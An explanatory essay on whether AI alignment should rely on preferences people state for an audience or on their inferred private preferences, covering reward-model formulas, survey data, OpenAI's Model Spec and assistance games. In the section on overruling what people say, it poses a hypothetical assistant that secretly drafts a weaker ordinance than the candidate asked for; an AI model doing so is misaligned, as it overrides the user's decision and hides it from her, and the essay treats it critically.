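# Aligning AI to preferences that people stated for an audience

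## How statements made for an audience become data about values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Nobody can write those wants down in full, so developers train systems on evidence of them, such as published text, survey answers, and people's choices between possible responses. Much of that evidence consists of statements people made to an audience, with words chosen to win votes or customers, protect their reputations, or avoid trouble.

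How much this matters depends on the alignment target, which is what developers train a system to satisfy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Statements are evidence about most of these, but a statement made to impress or persuade may be poor evidence about any of them.

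### A pledge, a promise and a review

Suppose a candidate for mayor tells a hall full of tenants that she will cap rent increases at three percent a year. Her audience is all voters who rent, including those outside the hall, and she wants their votes. In private she thinks caps discourage building. Under a literal reading, which treats a statement as a true report of the speaker's preference, she supports rent caps. Her pledge is probably better evidence of what she thinks tenants want than of what she wants herself.

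A cement company promises to halve its emissions by 2035. Customers, investors and regulators are listening, so the promise gains the company goodwill and perhaps some relief from a stricter rule. Its managers intend to make only the cuts that pay for themselves, so reading the promise literally would overstate how much the company values clean air. It is also unclear whose preference the promise expresses, since the communications office may have written it without the plant managers' agreement.

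The third speaker is a guest at a small hotel. The owner carried his bags and asked him at checkout for a kind online review. The street was loud and the mattress was bad, but he gives the hotel five stars. The owner and future travellers will see his name on the review. He gains the owner's good opinion and avoids an awkward moment. A recommender system that treated his rating as evidence that he liked the room might recommend another one like it.

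### Private and public, stated and revealed

A private preference is what a person would express or choose if no audience could reward or punish it. A public preference is what the person expresses in front of an audience, whether or not it matches the private one. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for the case where perceived social pressure makes the two differ.

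A stated preference is one that a person reports in words or on a rating scale. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice with consequences for the chooser. Either kind can be public or private. An anonymous questionnaire collects stated preferences with almost no audience, while a bidder at a charity auction reveals a preference by making a costly choice in front of a full room.

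The confusion can affect arguments about AI. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) contrasts people's stated wish for factually correct AI with their revealed demand for false content, citing the finding that falsehoods spread farther and faster online than the truth because people choose to share them. The divergence is real, but people share things in front of their followers, so the sharing may show what they like to be seen passing on. It is weaker evidence of what they would choose to read alone.

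In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which is widely used, 1,500 participants first described their preferences in a survey and then rated language models' responses in live conversations. Researchers can therefore track where the ratings depart from the survey. The ratings also had a small consequence, because the model that a participant rated highest took over the rest of the conversation (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

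Statements made for an audience also differ in purpose. A speaker chooses a strategic statement for its effect on what listeners do, and a performative one, in the everyday sense of the word, for how it makes the speaker look. The rent pledge is mainly strategic, because the candidate wants votes. It would be performative if she said the same thing at a dinner with friends who all favour caps, with no vote at stake. The company's promise is plausibly both. The guest's statement is mostly performative, because he mostly wants the owner to think well of him. Any of these statements may still be true, since a candidate who sincerely wants rent caps has just as much reason to announce it to a hall of tenants as one who doesn't.

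### Austin's other meaning of "performative"

In philosophy, "performative" means something else. Austin (1962) applied it in *How to Do Things with Words* to utterances such as "I do" at a wedding, "I name this ship" at a launch, and "I bet you sixpence". These sentences look like statements, but they report nothing and are neither true nor false. A person who says them in the right circumstances thereby marries, names the ship or makes the bet.

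Promises belong on this list too, though speakers may not mean them. Austin discusses Hippolytus, the hero of a Greek tragedy, who protests that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. Austin holds that a person who promises without intending to follow through acts in bad faith. The words are misleading and probably deceitful, but the person has still made a promise, and it is not void. Austin prefers the saying "our word is our bond", since treating a promise as an inward act would give the bigamist an excuse for his "I do".

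The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a promise seems to create an obligation directly, by an act of will, and that the speaker owes it only to those who received the promise. So the candidate owes the tenants a rent cap whatever she thinks of rent caps. A dataset that files her pledge under "supports rent caps" treats a promise as a report of her views. If she turned out to dislike rent caps, the label would be wrong, but she would still owe the tenants one. The guest's five-star review is a claim about his stay, not a promise, and it can mislead as any other claim can.

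It is debatable how far this applies to politics. Austin says that words perform an act only in suitable circumstances. A bet, for example, needs someone to accept it. One could argue that voters discount campaign talk so heavily that a pledge at a rally doesn't count as a promise.

Some social scientists use the word for speech that helps bring about what it describes, which is different from both display and promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* gives the example of the US Federal Reserve announcing that leading economic indicators are positive, which can help to make them so.

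### Gaps that no audience causes

What people say can also differ from what they want even when they are trying to be honest, partly because preferences are hard to put into words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the open-ended PRISM answers, found that people define even truthfulness, an apparently uncontroversial value, in varying and conflicting ways. Short answers also leave things out, and a person who doesn't mention a wish has not rejected it. People may not even have a finished preference to report. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that they construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons. The hotel guest might know that he slept badly without knowing what sort of mattress he would have preferred.

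Another reason is that people change their minds. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that raters' preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem when developers collect a label once and train on it repeatedly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises alignment methods more broadly for either targeting a fixed set of values or assuming that a user's currently inferred preferences will not change.

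An honest change of mind can look exactly like a lie from the outside. Suppose the candidate wins, reads a new study of housing supply and votes against the cap. The record would contain the same pledge and contrary vote whether or not she wanted the cap when she gave the speech.

The right remedy depends on which of these has happened. Anonymity helps a guest who is being polite but not one who cannot say what he wants. Better questions help the second guest, and asking again later catches a change of mind. Correction, which means adjusting a statement for the distortion its speaker seems to have introduced, suits only deliberate distortion. If the speaker was honest and later changed his mind, correction would replace a true report with a false one.

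### Pretraining text

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting a network to predict the next token (word fragment) in an enormous corpus, mostly from the web. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and, separately, by format. They had a large language model label sample pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels. They also measured how two popular quality filters, which developers use to keep only the better pages, change the mix of topics and formats.

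| Category in Wettig and colleagues | Share of corpus (%) | After the FineWeb-Edu filter (%) | After the DCLM-fasttext filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (topic) | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Product pages (format) | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organizational news, such as press releases (format) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| User reviews (format) | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Organizations' "About" pages (format) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

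The three invented statements all fit these categories, but the categories are too coarse to measure how much strategic speech a corpus contains. "Politics" covers geopolitics and protests as well as campaigns, and many reviews are sincere. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which scores pages for educational value, removes most of the reviews and keeps most of the press releases, while DCLM-fasttext does nearly the reverse and raises the share of politics by more than half. Developers who choose a filter for its effect on test scores therefore also change which audiences the remaining text was written for.

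Pretraining alone does not lead a model to interpret statements literally. The model learns to predict the words of the candidate's pledge, but the corpus may also contain a columnist's explanation of why she made it.

### Survey answers

After pretraining, developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, more focused set of examples, and survey answers are convenient for this. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey on subjects including religion, gender norms and democracy. They asked each model to answer as 63 demographic types of person and measured the distance between its answers and those of real respondents. Fine-tuning the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 training pairs took under 15 minutes on a single graphics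 processor and cut its measured error by 16.8% on the five types they targeted. But its worst errors shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

In this design, the respondents' answers count as correct. If respondents overstate their piety or their support for democracy to an interviewer, a model with a perfect score will overstate them by the same amount. Because a small number of examples can measurably change a model, even modest distortion in the answers could matter.

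Survey responses can also affect a model through its written rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate responses and explained their rankings. The company used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the existing document about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants might well care what the researchers think on these subjects.

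### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

The remaining route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many of these picks to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to produce responses that score highly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach.

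To turn picks into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$\Pr(\text{rater picks A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, s_A and s_B are their scores, and e is about 2.718. The formula converts the difference between the scores into the probability that one response is picked over the other. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being picked. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

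The formula contains no term for the rater's motive. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about rent control, one in favour and one sceptical, and 60 of them privately prefer the sceptical answer. If 20 of those 60 pick the favourable one because they think their employer expects it, the vote is 60 to 40 in favour, just as it would be if 60 raters sincerely supported rent control. The reward model then scores the favourable answer about 0.4 points above the sceptical one, when honest picks would have put it about 0.4 points below.

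Some versions of the Bradley–Terry formula multiply the score difference by a number that represents how consistently the rater chooses. This accounts for carelessness, but not for a rater who reliably picks what the employer wants, because that rater looks highly consistent. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses the formula to define a truthful answer, but allows that a person may strategically report something else. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model. A wish to please the employer fits that definition.

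Developers can also ask raters for their reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had participants score possible criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and write their own. Scores built from these criteria identified a rater's preferred response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful, but a reason is itself a stated preference, and a rater can choose one that sounds good. Participants could not see the criteria that others wrote, so the researchers were the only audience.

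### What to do with such statements

One view is that a system should hold people to their public words, so the candidate's pledge counts whatever she privately thinks of rent caps. A second is that it should infer the private preference behind the words, for example by working out from the guest's situation that he did not much like the room. A third is that it should learn from choices instead, such as what the cement company spends on its kilns.

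## The case for holding people to what they say in public

A defender of this view can grant that people didn't mean what they said in public, that the mayoral candidate dislikes rent caps and the hotel guest slept badly, and still think a system should act on what they said.

The case is that people have authority over their own requests, that listeners have a claim to see promises kept, that an audience discourages people from making demands they can't defend, and that letting a machine overrule what someone said is dangerous.

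### Authority over one's own requests

When a customer orders the fish, the waiter brings the fish, even if he noticed her looking at the steak. He may be right about what she would enjoy, but the choice is hers, and she made it when she ordered. If he could change her order by guessing at her appetite, she could no longer resist a craving by ordering something else.

Instructions to an AI assistant work in much the same way. Suppose the candidate wins and asks an assistant to draft an ordinance capping increases at three percent. If the assistant suspected that she disliked caps and drafted a weaker ordinance without telling her, it would be making a decision that belongs to her.

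The cement company is a harder case, because somebody needs the authority to speak for it. If the board approved the 2035 target, a plant manager's doubts don't change what the company has asked its planning software to aim for. If the communications office made up the target on its own, it is unclear whether the company has asked for anything.

The guest's review is not a request. If he later tells a booking assistant that he wants somewhere quiet, that instruction has his authority in a way the five-star review does not. Most pretraining text and survey answers aren't requests either, because the people who wrote them weren't telling a machine what to do. So this argument is strong where it applies, but it covers only a small part of the data that contains strategic statements.

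### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's policy for its own models tends to favour what people explicitly say. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the company treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. It also leaves room for inference, writing in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

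According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a new section on context in the Model Spec provides that a preference GPT infers from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. (OpenAI's rules rank highest, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users.) GPT should also distinguish what a user said from what it concluded, and should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference unless the user asks.

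A similar rule applies to opinions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask GPT to argue from a particular perspective, but GPT should not assume they want this merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. If the candidate has praised rent caps in ten earlier chats and now asks how caps affect housing supply, GPT should give her the evidence, whether or not she welcomes it. If she wants a speech in favour of caps, she can ask for one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains that requiring users to request a different factual stance explicitly keeps the shift visible.

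Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reads the document differently, as asking GPT to grasp what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. Both readings can be right, because GPT can infer details that an instruction leaves out without replacing the instruction. If the guest asks for a quiet room, GPT can reasonably assume that he means quiet at night and within his usual budget. It should not conclude that he would secretly prefer the loud hotel he gave five stars.

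The tendency to favor explicit words also predates October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions basically unchanged.

This is evidence of OpenAI's intentions more than of its models' behaviour, since the company acknowledges that the models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The Spec describes how a model should treat the people it is working for, and OpenAI deliberately leaves training methods out of it, so it does not settle how developers should interpret a campaign speech in training data or a rater's choice between two answers.

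### Promises that listeners rely on

In 1952 a Virginia restaurant owner named Zehmer, who had been drinking with a customer named Lucy, wrote on the back of a bill that he would sell Lucy his farm for $50,000. Zehmer later insisted he had been joking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court made him sell because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he meant it.

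Courts do not let a hidden reservation cancel an agreement, because listeners cannot inspect a speaker's intentions. If courts did, even sincere people would find it harder to reassure anybody. The same reasoning supports holding speakers to promises that no court would enforce.

The candidate's pledge fits this argument best. Some tenants may have voted for her because of the cap, or renewed a lease they would otherwise have given up. If a tenants' union asks an AI system what the new mayor has committed to, it should answer that she committed to a three percent cap, whatever her private opinion. A similar argument applies to the cement company's promise if a regulator postponed a stricter rule because of it. A system that helps the regulator monitor the company should measure its emissions against the promised cut of one half, not the smaller cut its managers had in mind.

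In March, OpenAI also pointed to public commitments in its Model Spec. The company says it will never use hidden system instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue, or for time spent in ways that don't benefit the user. Outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI wrote these commitments to please regulators and customers, but they can still hold the company to them and, because the text is public, see if it drops one.

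The argument is weak in the case of the hotel review. Travellers rely on reviews to be true, so the guest had a reason to be honest. Their reliance is no reason for a recommender to treat his five stars as accurate.

Even when a speaker has made a real promise, the argument establishes only what the speaker owes and to whom, and a developer needs to know more than that. The candidate made no promise to landlords or to people still looking for a home, but a system that serves the whole city has to consider them too. The tenants can also release her from her promise. If she comes to believe that the cap is stopping new building, she can go back to the hall and tell them, and they can respond.

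### What an audience filters out

Unlike the arguments so far, the political theorist Jon Elster's gives a reason to welcome some insincerity rather than just tolerate it. In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), he argued that people speaking before an audience find it hard to appeal openly to their own interests, so they appeal to reasons that others could accept. He called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

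Speaking in public can improve what people ask for without improving their motives. Suppose a cement company privately wants a subsidy for itself. It cannot say that to a parliamentary committee, so it argues that the state should reward any producer whose emissions fall below a benchmark. Elster's work on argument identifies two constraints on the company. It must be consistent, because it will look opportunistic if it abandons the principle when a rival benefits. The principle also must not fit the company's interest too perfectly, or listeners will see through it. The company therefore has to propose a benchmark that costs it something, and it ends up supporting a fairer scheme than the one it wanted.

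Robert Goodin made a related argument in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Theories of collective choice usually take everyone's preferences as given and then combine them. Goodin defended filtering some preferences out before combining them, in addition to having rights that block certain outcomes afterwards. An official who decided which of our wishes to ignore would be alarming. But Goodin observed that people do some of this laundering themselves, since they hold several sets of preferences and tend to put forward the more public-spirited ones when they take part in a collective decision. (Harsanyi, whose utilitarianism counts only people's "true preferences", also excludes malice, but there the theorist does the excluding.)

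Suppose a resident opposes a hostel for refugees because he dislikes foreigners, but at the public meeting he talks only about parking. If an AI system were built to satisfy private preferences and inferred his correctly, it would give weight to his dislike of foreigners, even though he chose not to put it to his neighbours. If it held him to his words instead, it would look into parking, which the city can measure and perhaps fix. This is probably the strongest argument for following public statements over private preferences, and it applies even when nobody has made a promise.

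Shame and awkwardness keep people from saying things they could defend, as well as things they couldn't. The candidate privately worries that caps discourage building. She could defend that worry to anyone, but she keeps it to herself because it would be unwelcome in a hall full of tenants. The guest was too embarrassed to mention the noisy street in his review, though the complaint would have helped every later traveller. Of the three, only the company seems to have replaced a worse aim with a better one because it had an audience.

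Elster knew that publicity has costs. He compared the convention that wrote the US constitution behind closed doors in Philadelphia in 1787 with the French assembly that debated before public galleries from 1789 to 1791. He thought the debates in Philadelphia were better, although secrecy also left more room for hard bargaining. The speakers in Paris were prone to demagoguery and to trying to outdo each other. James Madison, a delegate in Philadelphia, later recalled that secrecy had made it easier for members to change their minds, because they had no public position to defend. The pressure to be consistent in public, which can make a hypocrite stick to a fair principle, can therefore also keep an honest speaker from correcting a mistake.

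### Overruling what people say

A system that doesn't act on people's words has to act on a theory of what they really want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally and against optimising for immediate approval. But it also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism.

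OpenAI's alternative is for GPT to raise its doubts with the user. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the person's own decision. In the candidate's case, an assistant could tell her that some economists expect the cap to reduce building, and ask whether she wants an exemption for new homes. If she says no, it should draft the ordinance she asked for.

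A theory of hidden motives is also hard to contest. Suppose the assistant did weaken the ordinance, and told the candidate it had concluded she never wanted a cap. She replies that she does want one. If the assistant thinks she says such things to win votes, her denial fits its theory as well as an admission would. Either side could cite an explicit instruction in a dispute. Cornelißen reports that the new Spec also requires GPT to give full and accurate answers about how it used context, which would at least let the candidate discover the inference.

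Training models to doubt what people say in public also raises a concern about the developer's power. OpenAI argued in March that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Training models to judge people's sincerity carries a similar risk. It would affect everyone who used a popular model, whereas a human aide who second-guesses the mayor affects one office.

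How serious the paternalism is depends on what the system does with its guess. If a recommender discounts the guest's review and suggests a quieter hotel, he can ignore the suggestion. An analyst who doubts the cement company's promise is not being paternalistic towards anyone, and neither are survey researchers who lower a national turnout estimate because they know people exaggerate how often they vote. The objection is strongest when a system acts on a person's behalf, against what that person explicitly said, in a way they can't easily notice or undo. It gives developers little reason to leave a known distortion in their training data.

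### Standards that people agree on for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, shifts the focus away from individual preferences, whether public or private. It criticises the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI systems should therefore align with them. It proposes instead that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

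*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses hospitals as an example. Nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment, though both accept principles such as patient autonomy. Averaging the two groups' preferences could hide these differences. A standard for a particular tool could specify what the tool should do for each profession and for patients.

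This proposal favours public statements in one respect, because people can negotiate only over what they are willing to tell each other, and a wish that someone keeps private cannot become a term of the agreement. For example, a housing office might adopt an assistant under a standard, accepted by both tenants' groups and landlords, that requires it to explain the law accurately, help whoever asks, and not take sides on rent control. The mayor's private opinion of rent caps would not affect the assistant's behaviour, and neither would her pledge unless it became law or part of the standard. The proposal therefore does not justify holding individuals to everything they say. The cement company's promise would matter only if the parties wrote it into a standard, and the guest's review would be one input to a recommender whose duties hotels and travellers had agreed on.

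*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that agreement also guards against domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others. Working out what everyone would accept takes a lot of time and computation, so the paper proposes approximations for particular situations that take less of both. But a system that predicts what people would agree to is again guessing at their views, and that guess is no easier for them to contest than one about their motives.

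Real negotiators also make strategic statements, although the text they finally sign is public and they have all accepted it. A landlords' association that could accept a four percent cap, for example, may say that it will accept none. Li adds that participation puts the burden of articulating values on the groups themselves, so the quality of the result could depend on the institutions available to them. If the landlords have a permanent office and the tenants have two volunteers, the agreed standard may favour the landlords even though everyone signed it.

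### When the audience is a faction or a censor

The most obvious objection to relying on public statements is that an audience may stop people from saying what they think. A citizen of a one-party state who praises its leader in front of a local official is not free to voice dissent. People can also enforce a norm that few of them support, as happened among young Saudi men who privately favoured letting women work outside the home but underestimated how many others agreed. An AI system that held such people to their public statements would help keep the norm in place.

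In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. He added that an action can pass this test and still be wrong, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his principles. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that citizens should generally vote in public, because their votes affect others and they should have to answer for them. But he accepted the secret ballot where powerful people could coerce voters. He thought coercion by landlords, employers and customers had been the greater evil in Britain thirty years earlier, but that voters' own selfishness had since become the greater one. On Mill's account, whether publicity improves people's choices depends on what they have to fear from those watching.

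The objection defeats any general rule that public statements deserve more weight than private preferences. It leaves a narrower version standing, on which publicity counts in a statement's favour when the audience meets certain conditions:

- It includes the people who would bear the cost of what the speaker wants. The candidate spoke to tenants, so she never had to justify the cap to landlords or to people hoping to move to the city. At a meeting with all of them present, she would have needed better reasons.
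- Its members can question and criticise the speaker but cannot punish her in ways they have no right to. Voters may refuse to elect a candidate whose views they dislike. An employer who stops giving work to raters because of their opinions on rent control is abusing his position, and raters who fear this will pick the answers he likes.
- The speaker can stay silent at little cost. The guest could hardly refuse a kind review while the owner stood there holding his bags.
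- Its members have a roughly accurate idea of what the others think. Otherwise a speaker may defer to a majority that doesn't exist.
- It will be able to compare what the speaker says now with what she says later. The consistency that Elster describes has little force on someone who can tell each audience something different. The cement company does well here, since anyone can check a published target in 2035.

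Promises and requests also need some of these conditions. Few people think a promise made at gunpoint is binding, and a user who types an instruction under threat from someone else has not exercised any authority.

Holding people to their words still requires some inference, because applying the conditions means finding out who was listening and what they could do to the speaker. But the speaker and her critics can check these circumstances more easily than a claim about her motives. Unfortunately, datasets often leave them out. A file of hotel reviews would probably include a guest's five-star rating and the date, but not that the owner had asked him for five stars.

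## The case for inferring the private preference behind a statement

Suppose the hotel guest plans another trip. If a recommender takes his five-star rating literally and suggests a similar hotel, he will probably spend another night awake above a loud street. The welfare argument for inferring private preferences is that the benefit people get from a system depends on what they want, not on what they felt obliged to say.

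The guest's wish to please the owner was as real as his wish for sleep, but he satisfied it by posting the review. Staying at a second loud hotel would not please the owner further.

The argument fits the other two speakers less well. Whether a rent cap is good for tenants depends mostly on what tenants want, and the candidate's private opinion adds little. A cement company arguably has no welfare of its own. In these cases, the main reason to infer a private preference is to predict behaviour. Tenants would like to know whether the candidate will defend the cap when builders object, and a regulator would like to know whether the company will keep cutting emissions once the cheap cuts run out.

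### Harsanyi's manifest and true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi developed the welfare argument in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (reprinted in Sen and Williams's 1982 collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*). He started from a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that when we decide what is good or bad for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Under this principle, a recommender may not replace the guest's taste in hotels with a better one.

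People sometimes want things that are bad for them, so Harsanyi distinguished two kinds of preference. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than A. Ron would prefer A if he knew the facts, so Harsanyi counts A as the preference that matters.

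A true preference in this sense can differ from a private one. Ron would ask for B even if nobody were watching. If the candidate is wrong that rent caps discourage building, her true preference may be for a cap, which is what she told the tenants she wanted.

Harsanyi conceded that sadism, envy and resentment may well be among someone's true preferences, but he excluded them from social utility, the total he thought morality should maximise. Defenders of inference can respond similarly to the case of the resident who dislikes foreigners and complains only about parking. A system could infer the dislike and then give it no weight. Somebody would still have to decide which preferences are antisocial, and Harsanyi admitted that nobody had a satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate.

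Harsanyi came closest to discussing performative statements in the later paper, where he wrote about "spurious preferences". Some people pretend to have preferences that they think are fashionable or sophisticated. They may eventually convince themselves, or lose track of what they do want. Harsanyi would not count such preferences as real.

To infer a private preference, a system has to remove the audience's effect on what the person said. To infer a true preference, it also has to correct the person's beliefs and reasoning, and Harsanyi acknowledged that we often lack reliable information even about manifest preferences. The more the system corrects, the more room it has to substitute its own opinions, which makes the charge of paternalism harder to answer. Inference is therefore easier to defend when it stops at the private preference, or corrects only plain factual mistakes like Ron's.

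Stopping there also has a drawback. In their introduction, Sen and Williams point out that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom. Such a person may have no suppressed wish behind the public statement for a system to find.

### Correction by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a precise way to correct a statement for its audience:

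$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{statement, audience}) \propto P(\text{preference}) \times P(\text{statement} \mid \text{preference, audience})$$

The left side is the probability that the speaker has a certain preference, given what she said and to whom. It is proportional to the product of two numbers. One is the prior probability, meaning how common the preference is among people like her before she speaks. The other is the chance that someone with that preference would say this to this audience. (This sketch assumes that the audience itself carries no information about the preference.)

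In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 hotel stays are good and 300 are bad. Satisfied guests post five stars 95% of the time. Dissatisfied guests do so 60% of the time if the owner asks them in person at checkout, but 30% if a website asks them a week later.

| | Owner asks in person | Website asks later |
|---|---|---|
| Five-star reviews after good stays | 665 | 665 |
| Five-star reviews after bad stays | 180 | 90 |
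| Probability of a good stay, given five stars | 665/845 = 0.79 | 665/755 = 0.88 |
| Probability of a good stay, given fewer than five | 35/155 = 0.23 | 35/245 = 0.14 |

Taking a five-star review literally means putting the probability of a good stay at 1, and ignoring the review means leaving it at 0.70. The corrected probability is between the two. Even when the owner asked, a five-star guest probably did enjoy his stay, so correction rarely means believing the opposite of what someone said. How much a review counts depends on how differently satisfied and dissatisfied guests behave. If dissatisfied guests posted five stars as often as satisfied guests do, 95% of the time, the probability would stay at 0.70.

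Knowing the audience matters a good deal. If half the reviews came from each setting and the dataset didn't record which, every five-star review would imply a good stay with probability 0.83. That figure is too high for the reviews the owner asked for and too low for the others.

The system can use other evidence about the individual in the same way. Suppose the guest also complained to the front desk about noise, as 5% of satisfied guests and 40% of dissatisfied guests do. If complaining makes no difference to how either group rates the hotel, the probability that he had a good stay falls from 0.79 to 0.32, which gives the system a decent reason to think he was being polite.

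The same rule explains why it matters where the candidate spoke. Suppose half of all candidates privately favour rent caps. In front of tenants, 90% of supporters and 80% of opponents would pledge one, so her pledge raises the probability that she favours caps only from 0.50 to 0.53. In front of landlords, perhaps 30% of supporters and 2% of opponents would make the same pledge, so making it there would raise the probability to 0.94.

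Inferring the private preference requires an estimate of how often dissatisfied guests flatter the owner, and proofs show that the statements alone may not reveal that frequency.

### Inferring a goal from what someone does

AI researchers have used a similar inference to model how a machine could learn what a person wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make those actions good choices. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using this method for alignment. The first is that a robot could adopt the person's reward as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot aim to maximize the person's reward instead.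 The second, harder problem is that the method assumes the person acts as though nobody were learning from her, so it ignores the possibility that she is teaching.

One alternative is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and updates its beliefs as it watches what the human does.

In the paper's example, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely, and expects her to make two staples if θ is below one third. When she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and one third, with an average of one sixth. The paper proves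 that the robot now does best by acting as if θ equaled that average. At one sixth, 90 staples are worth 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for 90 paperclips, so it makes staples.

A human who understands this has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, for a total value of about 46.9 (92 × 0.51). If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains about four overall. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

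This is Bayesian inference that assumes the speaker chooses her actions partly to be understood. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the human's role as pedagogic and the robot's as pragmatic. The human acts to convey useful information, and the robot interprets her actions as chosen for that purpose.

These models, now usually called assistance games, have grown much larger. Early versions had around ten or fewer possible values for the hidden goal, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has roughly 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, a human and an assistant who learn separately can average at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The model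 lets the human's preferences change between rounds, but it still gives both players the same reward, so neither can gain by misleading the other.

### Speakers who would rather not be understood

The robot can reasonably trust the human because they share a reward. That assumption is a good one when the guest privately tells his own booking assistant that he needs a quiet room, because he gains by being understood. But he wrote his five-star review for the owner, so a recommender would trust the review too much if it assumed he had written it to teach the recommender his preferences.

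The candidate has a reason to hide her view. Her reward is winning the election, and the tenants' reward is affordable housing. If the tenants reasoned like the robot, they would assume she chose the words that best conveyed her view of rent caps, when she chose the ones most likely to win their votes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that people whose incentives conflict may misrepresent their preferences.

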